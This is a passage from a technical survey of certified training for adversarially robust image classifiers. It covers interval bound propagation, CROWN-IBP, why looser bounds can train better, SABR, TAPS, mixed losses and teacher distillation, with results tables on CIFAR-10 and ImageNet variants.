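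$$\text{gain} = \frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|w|,$$

where E|w| is the average size of a weight. Common initialisation methods choose weights of a size proportional to 1/√n. This keeps ordinary signals stable, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Interval widths are never negative and can't cancel, so the gain grows in proportion to √n. The same difference between random and aligned contributions made FGSM so much stronger than random noise.

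| Inputs per neuron | Gain, Xavier initialisation | Gain, orthogonal initialisation | Gain, IBP initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.30 | 2.09 | 1.01 |
| 576 | 6.00 | 9.58 | 1.00 |
| 1,152 | 8.48 | 13.54 | 1.00 |
| 32,768 | 45.25 | 72.22 | 1.00 |

Xavier initialisation is a common default, and Gowal and colleagues used orthogonal initialisation. In their large CIFAR-10 network, each neuron has 576 inputs in the second and third layers, 1,152 in the fourth and fifth, and 32,768 in the sixth. The gains of these five layers multiply to roughly 1.2 million, so the intervals in the sixth layer start out about that many times as wide as those in the first. Raising ε slowly gives training time to shrink them.

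Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute value of such a weight is 2/n, so the gain is exactly 1 at every layer.

### Inactive ReLUs

The second problem is that training on interval bounds pushes neurons towards being inactive. A ReLU that is inactive over the whole ball outputs exactly zero, so its interval has no width, while the interval of an active or undecided ReLU has some width. A neuron that is inactive for nearly every image contributes nothing to the classification and passes no gradient back, so the network loses part of its capacity. Shi and colleagues found that a shorter training schedule made this problem worse.

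Their main remedy was batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a batch of images, then applies a learned shift and scale. The first shift moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so fewer neurons have intervals entirely below it. Shi and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation from the unaltered images. They added batch normalisation after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the last, whereas earlier networks with certified training had used it in some layers or not at all.

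They also added two penalties that apply while ε is rising. The first applies when a layer's average interval is too wide compared with the pixels' intervals. The second applies when the active neurons in a layer contribute much more or much less than the inactive ones to the layer's mean and variance. The weight of both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its target, and training then uses only the worst-case loss.

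The effect of each change is clearest for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Training lasted 160 epochs, including one of ordinary training and 80 during which ε increased. The errors are averages over five runs, and the verified errors were computed using only interval bounds.

| Changes to plain IBP | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation in convolutional layers only | 57.21% | 69.21% |
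| Full batch normalisation | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| Full batch normalisation and IBP initialisation | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| Full batch normalisation and both penalties | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| All of them | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Full batch normalisation accounted for well over half of the improvement, and nearly all of that came from adding it to the one hidden fully connected layer, which has 32,768 inputs per neuron. The new initialisation made the result slightly worse when added to batch normalisation alone. Shi and colleagues suggest that its small weights reduce the variation in the network's outputs, which may slow learning while ε is small. The initialisation helped when combined with the penalties, and Shi and colleagues report a larger benefit for deeper networks.

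Shi and colleagues emphasise a verified error of 65.03%, but this is the best of five runs, so the average of 65.58% is the safer figure. That average is still almost three points better than the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues obtained from interval bounds after 3,200 epochs. Shi and colleagues add that, according to another group, the earlier run also included some PGD training. Plain IBP with full batch normalisation already improved on the earlier result, at 67.01%. Two residual network designs with the same improvements as CNN7 averaged 65.91% and 66.91%, so neither beat it.

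The whole run took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 45 card-hours for the 3,200-epoch schedule. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, 80 epochs gave a verified error of 82.36%, while the best earlier result was 84.14% after 800 epochs. The network still misclassified 74.29% of the unaltered images.

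## Why looser bounds train better networks

A tighter relaxation usually lets a verifier prove more images safe on a finished network, but training with one tends to produce a network on which fewer images can be proved safe. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared intervals with CROWN, a linear bound similar to Wong and Kolter's. On an ordinary MNIST network, CROWN was tighter, scoring 3.36 against 0.73 for intervals, as measured by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. But a small convolutional network trained with CROWN had a certified accuracy of only 70.2% at ε = 0.3, compared with 86.8% when trained with intervals.

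The hybrid zonotopes of DiffAI are strictly tighter than intervals, so on any network they certify every image that intervals certify. They would therefore certify at least 86.8% of the images on the interval-trained network. Yet training with hybrid zonotopes produced a network with a certified accuracy of only 83.7%, even though better weights existed.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combined the two kinds of bound in CROWN-IBP. A forward pass of interval arithmetic gives every ReLU its limits l and u. A backward pass then starts from the margins and replaces each undecided ReLU with straight-line bounds, much as Wong and Kolter's method does. The main difference is the lower line. CROWN chooses the one that leaves less area below the upper line, which is h ≥ z if u is larger than −l and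 h ≥ 0 otherwise.

Full CROWN needs such backward passes for every neuron, because it also uses them to calculate the limits l and u. CROWN-IBP needs them only for the margins, so with ten classes the backward part takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

In the toy network, the interval limits on the two ReLUs are exact, so the backward pass proves a margin of at least 0.5, the same as the triangle relaxation. Intervals alone give −0.5. CROWN-IBP trains on a mixture of the two bounds:

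$$m = (1-\beta)\, m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\, m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}.$$

Both are valid lower bounds on the margin, so any mixture of them is valid too. With β = 1/2, the toy network's bound would be 0. Training usually starts with β = 1 and lowers it to 0 while ε rises to its target, so the final stage uses only plain intervals.

Zhang and colleagues retrained Gowal and colleagues' large network with both methods. In each row of the table, both methods use the same weighting of clean and worst-case loss.

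| Dataset and ε | IBP, clean error | IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, clean error | CROWN-IBP, verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 38.54% | 55.21% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.41% | 71.22% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.88% | 78.91% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

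CROWN-IBP had lower clean and verified errors than IBP in every row. Zhang and colleagues also varied the weighting at 8/255. At a verified error of 70%, IBP had a clean error of about 55% and CROWN-IBP about 45%. Comparing the methods across weightings is more informative than comparing a single pair of errors. Kaulen and colleagues argue that tuning certified training for one objective can obscure how the methods compare, and they recommend comparing the whole range of trade-offs.

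### Ending on intervals

The linear bound is most useful early in training, when intervals are very wide and can make training unstable. At large radii it seems to hurt training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3, and measured the size of the weights in its second convolutional layer. With the linear method of Wong and colleagues, the weights didn't grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank while the verified error climbed. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the verified error rose much less. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear bounds restrict the network too strongly at large radii, which is why their schedule ends with β = 0. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they kept β = 1 throughout.

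Linear bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds on ordinary networks, but the order can reverse by the end of training with intervals. On an IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, intervals gave a verified error of 10.68%, while CROWN's linear bounds gave 65.26%. This can happen because a straight line is sometimes a worse lower limit than zero. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 3, CROWN bounds the output h with h ≥ z, which allows h to be as low as −1, while the interval rule gives h ≥ 0.

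Later work also reduced the need for a linear bound at the start of training. Shi and colleagues' best IBP run had a verified error of 65.03% at 8/255, compared with 66.94% for CROWN-IBP.

### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to how the loss changes with the weights. One problem is that some relaxations make the loss jump. Their example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one adjustable constant w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w up to 1, the lowest output is 1, and interval bounds give this value.

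CROWN also gives a lower bound of 1 on the output while w is between −1 and 0. Just above 0, the ReLU's upper limit, 1 + w, exceeds 1 − w, so CROWN switches to the line h ≥ z and its lower bound becomes w. The bound therefore falls from 1 to 0 as w passes 0, although the network has barely changed. Suppose the network is trained to make this bound small, starting at w = 0.3. Gradient descent lowers w until it passes 0 and the bound jumps back to 1. The gradient there is zero, so w stops changing.

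Hybrid zonotope bounds jump for a different reason, which is their extra precision over interval arithmetic. The difference between two identical neurons, both equal to ReLU(x + w), is always 0. While each ReLU could be either active or inactive, a hybrid zonotope treats them as unrelated, and its lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become permanently active, the hybrid zonotope accounts for their equality, and the bound jumps to 0. Interval arithmetic never accounts for it, so its bound stays at −2.

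### Sensitivity to the weights

Jovanović and colleagues prove that intervals and Wong and Kolter's linear bound change continuously with the weights. But the linear bound can curve sharply, because the slope of its upper line, u/(u − l), is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the weights. Each later layer multiplies and adds such ratios, and the results determine the slopes of the next layer.

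To measure this, Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and write the final bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. They call the highest possible degree the sensitivity. For intervals and hybrid zonotopes it is 1, so the bound consists of straight pieces. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the sensitivity of CROWN or Wong and Kolter's bound can be up to 6 × 100² = 60,000. This is a worst case, but a function of such high degree can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

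The table shows the results for convolutional networks. "CROWN-IBP, fixed" uses the linear bound on the margins throughout training, without switching to interval bounds.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Jumps | Sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | no | low | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | yes | low | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
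| CROWN-IBP, fixed | 2.15 | yes | high | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | no | high | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | high | 70.2% | 23.4% | out of memory |

The last three columns give certified accuracy, calculated with the relaxation used in training. Intervals did best in all three and in two of three further tests. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where the fixed version of CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and intervals reached 40.4%.

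Intervals are the only relaxation in the table with neither problem, which fits the explanation, but the explanation doesn't predict the order of the others. The hybrid zonotope has one problem, yet it did worse on both SVHN and CIFAR-10 than the fixed CROWN-IBP, which has two. Jovanović and colleagues accept that the effect of each property depends on the setting. They also tried to repair the relaxations, but removing one fault often created another. One change that made CROWN continuous also made it much looser, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals.

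Their clearest evidence comes from deliberately loosening interval bounds. In one version, they widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. In the others, the widening never exceeded that amount but jumped up and down as the weights changed, so these bounds were always tighter. With that amount set to 1, the fixed version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0% on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps reached 81.8%, so tightness helped, but the one with the most reached only 57.0%. With the amount set to 2, the three figures were 73.4%, 78.3% and 11.3%, and a network can get 11.3% by answering "one" to every image. Frequent jumps can therefore ruin training even when the bound is tighter.

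Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, named smoothness as the missing factor, which they measure by how much the loss varies along the training path. In their runs, the interval loss started higher than the loss from tighter bounds, but varied less and ended lower. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a loss without jumps, so it can't cover CROWN or the hybrid zonotope. Both groups attribute the difficulty to optimisation.

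### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima cause the paradox, smoothing them away should make tight bounds useful. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,[L(\theta + e)],$$

where e is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Averaging turns a jump into a slope. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable under mild conditions, and that its local optima are less sharp. The choice of σ matters. On one network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

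The exact average is too expensive to calculate, so the first of their two methods samples it. It adds a random change to all the weights, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses. Repeating this with many random changes shows which directions lower the smoothed loss, without any backpropagation. The table gives the certified accuracy of a small three-layer network trained on intervals or CROWN, with ordinary gradients or with this kind of smoothing. (Balauca and colleagues use the name DeepPoly for CROWN's relaxation, which is mathematically identical.)

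| Dataset and ε | Intervals, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

The same exact verifier, MN-BaB, checked every network, so intervals didn't win the ordinary runs just because interval-trained networks are easy to certify with intervals. With smoothing, CROWN beat intervals in all four settings, but at the two large radii it led by less than half a point, and intervals with ordinary gradients remained the best method. On MNIST at 0.3, smoothing raised CROWN's certified accuracy by more than seven points. At 8/255 it lowered the results for both bounds, and CROWN won only because intervals lost more. The comparison is also imperfect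 because the smoothed runs started from adversarially trained networks and sampled only a small fraction of the possible directions, which Balauca and colleagues say slows training.

A faster method calculates ordinary gradients at two randomly altered copies of the weights and averages them. It has no guarantee at a jump, since the gradients on either side don't show that the jump is there, but it works for larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network with about 281,000 weights reached these certified accuracies:

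- intervals: 45.36%
- CROWN with ordinary gradients: 53.16%
- CROWN with averaged gradients: 54.91%

CROWN beat IBP by almost eight points here before any smoothing. The paradox is therefore weaker at small radii. The method of Wong and colleagues had also beaten IBP at these radii, and Zhang and colleagues never switched to IBP there. Balauca and colleagues expect tight bounds to matter more in deeper networks, because IBP's errors accumulate from layer to layer. They couldn't test this on CNN7, because CROWN still requires too much computation for that network, and they leave open whether the paradox has causes besides the shape of the loss.

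### How training makes intervals exact

An interval-trained network can be easy to certify with intervals because training changes how closely the intervals fit the network's real outputs. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this fit by propagation tightness, the radius of the smallest box containing all the real outputs divided by the radius of the interval box. Tightness is 1 if the intervals are exact and close to 0 if they are very loose.

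For two linear layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, the two radii are

$$r_{\text{smallest}} = |W_2 W_1|\,\varepsilon, \qquad r_{\text{interval}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon.$$

The smallest box and the interval arithmetic box differ only in when absolute values are taken. To find the smallest box, we multiply the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval arithmetic takes the absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation.

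In the linear part of the toy network, the sum of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is 2·x1. On the ball of radius 1, the sum's true radius is 2 and its interval radius is 4, so the tightness is 0.5. The input x2 reaches the sum along one positive and one negative path, and its contributions cancel in the exact sum but not in interval arithmetic. Changing x1 − x2 to x1 + x2 makes both paths positive. The sum is then 2·x1 + 2·x2, both radii are 4, and the tightness is 1. But both hidden neurons now calculate x1 + x2, so the network can't represent x1 − x2 or distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1).

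Mao and colleagues prove that intervals are exact for every box in a two-layer linear network only if no input reaches any output by paths of opposite sign. This severely limits the functions such a network can calculate. If a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall matrix are free, or 19 of 100 when d is ten. Such a network can't output both the sum and the difference of two inputs. Setting some weights to zero avoids the restriction, because one neuron can then calculate the sum and another the difference, each feeding a single output. But those neurons can't contribute to anything else, so the network needs more neurons.

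### Width and depth

At the start of training, the weights are random and nearly every pair of neurons has conflicting paths between them. For two linear layers with d hidden neurons between them, Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness is about 1.25/√d, or 0.056 for 500 neurons. Tightness falls exponentially with depth, and for six linear layers with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Making all the weights smaller doesn't improve the tightness, because it shrinks both boxes equally. Shi and colleagues' initialisation therefore stops the intervals from growing but doesn't make them fit better.

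Mao and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the gradients, the part of the interval loss caused by ε pushes a linear network towards higher tightness. Another theorem shows why width still matters after training. Suppose the data vary in only k directions of a much larger space. A layer with k neurons can then store every data point without loss, but not the boxes around them. If the directions are random, reconstructing the inputs from 50 such neurons makes the interval radius about 32 times as large, and even the smallest possible box is about 5.6 times as large as the original. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth.

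Mao and colleagues calculated the tightness for ReLU networks on balls small enough that no ReLU changes state within them. On a small MNIST network, their result was within 0.5% of the exact value up to a radius of 0.05. They then compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The table includes COLT, a certified training method that doesn't use interval bounds, with accuracies from its original paper.

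| Training and ε | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| COLT, 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| COLT, 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

IBP made the intervals almost exact but greatly reduced clean accuracy. This loss was unnecessary at 2/255, where COLT, with a tightness below 0.01, certified more images. At 8/255, IBP certified more. In a separate test with a smaller network, IBP had lower certified accuracy than plain PGD training at radii up to 0.005 and higher certified accuracy from 0.01 upwards. An exact verifier is more likely to succeed on a network with loose intervals when the radius is small, which is why methods that apply a weaker interval penalty do well at small radii.

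The predictions about depth and width mostly held up. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening CNN7 usually helped a little. Doubling its width raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.46% to 19.92% on Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98% with the extra width, although Mao and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy in every setting.

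### What exact intervals leave possible

Despite these restrictions, accurate networks with useful interval bounds do exist, as Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval output on every box in the region matches the function's true range to within δ. Networks that compute the same function can still have different interval bounds. Baader and colleagues show two networks that both compute 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, where the interval bounds are [0, 1.5] for one and exactly [0, 1] for the other.

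Their proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid. The error from interval arithmetic on each slice is at most the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute to the error on any box. The construction can't be used for images, because a grid with only two points per pixel value would have 2^3072 points for a CIFAR-10 picture. Wang (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extends the theorem to other activation functions and shows that no efficient construction exists.

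Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, seem to prove the opposite with three points on which interval bounds cannot certify any ReLU network at every radius below 1. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, and the balls around neighbouring points touch at radius 1. A network that is robust at every smaller radius must have a positive output between −1 and 1 and a negative output just outside, so its output is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. The paper proves that whenever a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, some box strictly between them has an interval bound that includes that output. Here, that box lies inside the ball of radius 1 around 0 and its bound includes 0, so certification fails at some radius below 1.

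The two theorems are compatible. For every radius below 1, there is a network that intervals can certify, but no single network works for all these radii. The function 1 − |x| classifies the three points correctly. At radius 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 around 0 and at most −0.1 around the other two points. Baader and colleagues' theorem with δ = 0.05 therefore gives a network that intervals can certify at radius 0.9. That network will fail at some larger radius below 1, perhaps 0.99. A smaller δ gives another network that works at 0.99 but fails even closer to 1.

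Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, which holds at a fixed radius. If nine or more points lie two units apart on a line with alternating labels, intervals can't certify any of these networks at a radius of 0.5, although at least one of them always classifies the points robustly. This doesn't contradict Baader and colleagues either, since their construction uses more layers.

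Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation for the gap between certified accuracies of about 60% on CIFAR-10 and ordinary accuracies above 95%. The three-point theorem doesn't support this explanation very well, because benchmarks test a single radius and the theorem allows a network to be certified at any one radius below the point where the balls touch. Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that every robust network has a counterpart with about the same accuracy, and that intervals can certify the counterpart almost as well as a complete verifier could certify the original. However, the counterpart may be far too large to build, or gradient descent may be unable to find it.

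## Training between an attack and a proof

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT certified more images than IBP, although interval bounds were almost useless on COLT's network. Interval bounds don't have to be tight if an exact verifier checks the network after training. The leading methods since 2022 rely on this by training on a loss between the lower bound from an attack and the upper bound from interval arithmetic, then certifying images with a branch-and-bound verifier.

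The training loss therefore no longer has to be a valid bound. The verifier uses only the finished weights, so its proofs hold regardless of how the network was trained. If the loss underestimated the worst case for an image, the verifier fails to certify that image, which lowers certified accuracy but does not produce a false certificate.

Verification takes a long time. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about seven hours to train and three days to certify on part of one graphics processor. Each correctly classified test image went through AutoAttack first, then through plain interval bounds, CROWN, and CROWN with tuned slopes. Only the images still undecided went on to the branch-and-bound stage of α,β-CROWN, which ran for up to 400 seconds per image.

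### A small box around an adversarial example

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which applies interval arithmetic to a small part of the ball. For each training image x, it works as follows:

1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1, and set the radius of the small box to τ = λε.
2. Run PGD in the full ball and keep the image with the highest loss.
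3. If any pixel of that image is more than ε − τ from its original value, move it back to that distance. A box of radius τ around the result then fits inside the ball.
4. Carry this box through the network with the interval rules, and put the lower bounds on the margins into the cross-entropy formula.

With λ = 1, the box is the whole ball and the method is ordinary IBP. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a single attacked image and the method becomes adversarial training.

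Suppose the attack on the toy network searches the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) and finds (1, 1), where the margin is 1.5. With λ = 1/2, step 3 moves this point to (0.5, 0.5), and the small box is [0, 1] × [0, 1]. On this box, x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2 and x1 − x2 between −1 and 1, so h1 is at most 2 and h2 at most 1. This bounds their sum by 3. The exact maximum is 2, and intervals on the whole ball give a bound of 4. The margin used in training is therefore 0.5. With λ = 0.05, it would be 1.4, close to the true minimum of 1.5.

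SABR's loss depends on the point the attack finds. If PGD starts at (−0.8, 0), both ReLUs are off, the gradient is zero and the attack stays there. The small box is then [−1, 0] × [−0.5, 0.5]. Neither neuron exceeds 0.5 on this box, so the resulting margin is 2.5, although the ball contains images with a margin of 1.5. SABR's loss can therefore be lower than the true worst loss, which never happens with IBP. SABR also multiplies the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, as Kaulen and colleagues describe, which moves the loss further from a valid bound.

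### Why a small box helps so much

Shrinking the box can reduce the looseness of the intervals more than proportionally. For a ReLU whose input interval is centred at −1, a radius of 2 gives an input interval of [−3, 1] and an output interval of [0, 1]. Halving the radius to 1 gives an input interval of [−2, 0] and an output of exactly 0, so the output interval no longer has any width.

Müller and colleagues prove that if negative centres are more common than positive ones, as they found in trained networks, the average output width of a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the input width. The effect compounds from layer to layer. Most affine layers in their networks widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100.

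They also counted the ReLUs in networks trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using λ = 0.05 for SABR. The last column uses intervals on the whole ball.

| Training | Active on unaltered images | Undecided over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

The SABR network keeps almost as many neurons active as the PGD network, so it has lost less of its capacity than the IBP network. It still has few enough undecided ReLUs for branch and bound to be practical.

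Müller and colleagues then trained networks with λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and checked the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with three verifiers. At λ = 1, all three certified about the same number of images. As λ fell, clean and adversarial accuracy rose, while the share that intervals could certify dropped quickly. The share that the exact verifier MN-BaB could certify rose at first and fell only when the box became too small. The share that CROWN's linear bounds could certify fell more slowly than the share for intervals, but it didn't rise as the networks became more accurate. SABR would therefore have looked like a failure in 2018, when Gowal and colleagues could judge a network fairly well using intervals alone.

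| Dataset and ε | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | SABR, clean | SABR, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92% | 17.87% | 28.85% | 20.46% |

SABR's ten-point gain over IBP in certified accuracy at 2/255 is partly due to how the two methods were compared. The IBP figures come from Shi and colleagues, who verified with interval bounds. When Mao and colleagues later tuned both methods in the same software, the gap shrank to 7.6 points, with IBP certifying 55.99% and SABR 63.61%. At 8/255, IBP certified 35.28% and SABR 35.34%, and SABR's only real advantage was about four points of clean accuracy.

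### Intervals first, then an attack

*TAPS* (2023) combines the two kinds of training differently, by splitting the network into two parts. Interval arithmetic carries the whole ball through the first part and produces a box of possible values for the neurons at the split. PGD then searches this box for the values that give the highest loss when passed through the second part.

Suppose the box at the division lets neurons a and b each take any value between 0 and 2, and the remaining layers compute ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by 2 and their sum by 4. But the two ReLUs can't both be positive, so the true maximum over the box is 2, and no attack can exceed it. Attacking the later layers therefore avoids the looseness that intervals would add there. The box may still contain values that no image produces, which makes the loss too high, and the attack may miss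 the worst point in the box, which makes the loss too low. The hope is that these errors roughly cancel.

Training also needs a gradient for the first part. PGD doesn't supply one in the usual way, because it returns a point in the box with no formula linking that point to the box's limits. TAPS adds a rule, called the gradient connector, so that both parts can train together. For example, if the attack has pushed a neuron to its upper limit, lowering that limit should lower the loss.

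TAPS needs much more computation than SABR because it runs a separate attack for every class. With ten classes, ten attack steps and the network's computation split equally between its two parts, the formulas in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* give 56 times the computation of ordinary training for TAPS and 12 times for SABR. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball.

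### Mixing losses or margins

A simpler approach is to calculate both bounds and mix them. In 2023, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues defined a family of expressive losses, each with a weight α between 0 and 1. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) defines such a loss as one that equals the attack's loss at α = 0, rises continuously with α, and equals the interval loss at α = 1. SABR fits this definition if its box fraction is used as α.

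Three others mix the bounds directly. MTL-IBP averages the losses, CC-IBP averages the margins and then calculates the loss, and Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad m_{\text{CC}} = (1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, m_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\, L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

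In the toy network, a successful attack gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20, while the interval bounds give a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97. With equal weights, CC-IBP averages the two margins to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.59, and Exp-IBP gives 0.44. At the same α, MTL-IBP's loss is always at least as high as CC-IBP's because cross-entropy is convex in the margins.

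All these losses lie between the attack's loss and the interval loss, but each can be above or below the true worst loss. Here the true worst loss is 0.20, the same as the attack's, so every mixture with a positive α is too high. If the attack had found a loss far below the true worst, a mixture with a small α could have been too low.

Which method is better seems to depend on the goal. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically over each method's settings and found that, in general, SABR did better where clean accuracy was high and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy mattered more.

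### Copying a robust teacher's features

Adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy than certified ones and usually resist attacks better, even though verifiers can prove little about them. Two methods from 2026 use such a network as a teacher for a student network with the same architecture. The student also trains on interval bounds.

De Palma introduced CC-DIST in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Its loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between the student's and the teacher's features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer. The penalty also mixes an attack with intervals. Suppose one of the teacher's features is 2 on the unaltered image. The student's value is 1.6 on the attacked image, and its interval over the ball is [1, 3.2]. With α = 1/2, the mixed limits are 1.3 and 2.4. The lower limit is further from 2,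 so the penalty for this feature is 0.7² = 0.49.

The table gives averages over six runs of each method.

| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP, clean | CC-IBP, certified | CC-DIST, clean | CC-DIST, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

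The teacher improved clean accuracy in every row. It also improved certified accuracy, except at 8/255, where the difference is well within the variation between runs. On ImageNet, both methods certified more than twice as many images as Gowal and colleagues, who certified 6.13%.

De Palma also ran a verifier on the teachers, using the first 500 test images of each dataset and up to 600 seconds per image. It certified 1.2% of the CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255 and none at 8/255. It certified none of the ImageNet images but 17.4% of those from Tiny ImageNet. Mao and colleagues had tested only ten images per network and certified none. Adversarial training evidently doesn't always rule out proofs, at least when the radius is small and training also penalizes large weights, as it did for De Palma's teachers.

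### Copying a robust teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, uses only the teacher's class probabilities. The student sees an attacked image and has to reproduce the probabilities p that the teacher gives the unaltered one. If the student's probabilities are q, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

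The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero when they match. Its gradient is the same as in adversarial training that uses the teacher's probabilities in place of the label.

This gives the student a finite target margin. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the attack's loss, but with a teacher whose logits are 4, 2 and 1, the best margin over the strongest rival class is exactly 2. AD-CERT's developers suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother, though they didn't measure smoothness directly. The divergence isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT falls outside the strict definition of an expressive loss.

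They compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST using the same teachers, software and verifier. The adversarial accuracies come from AutoAttack.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
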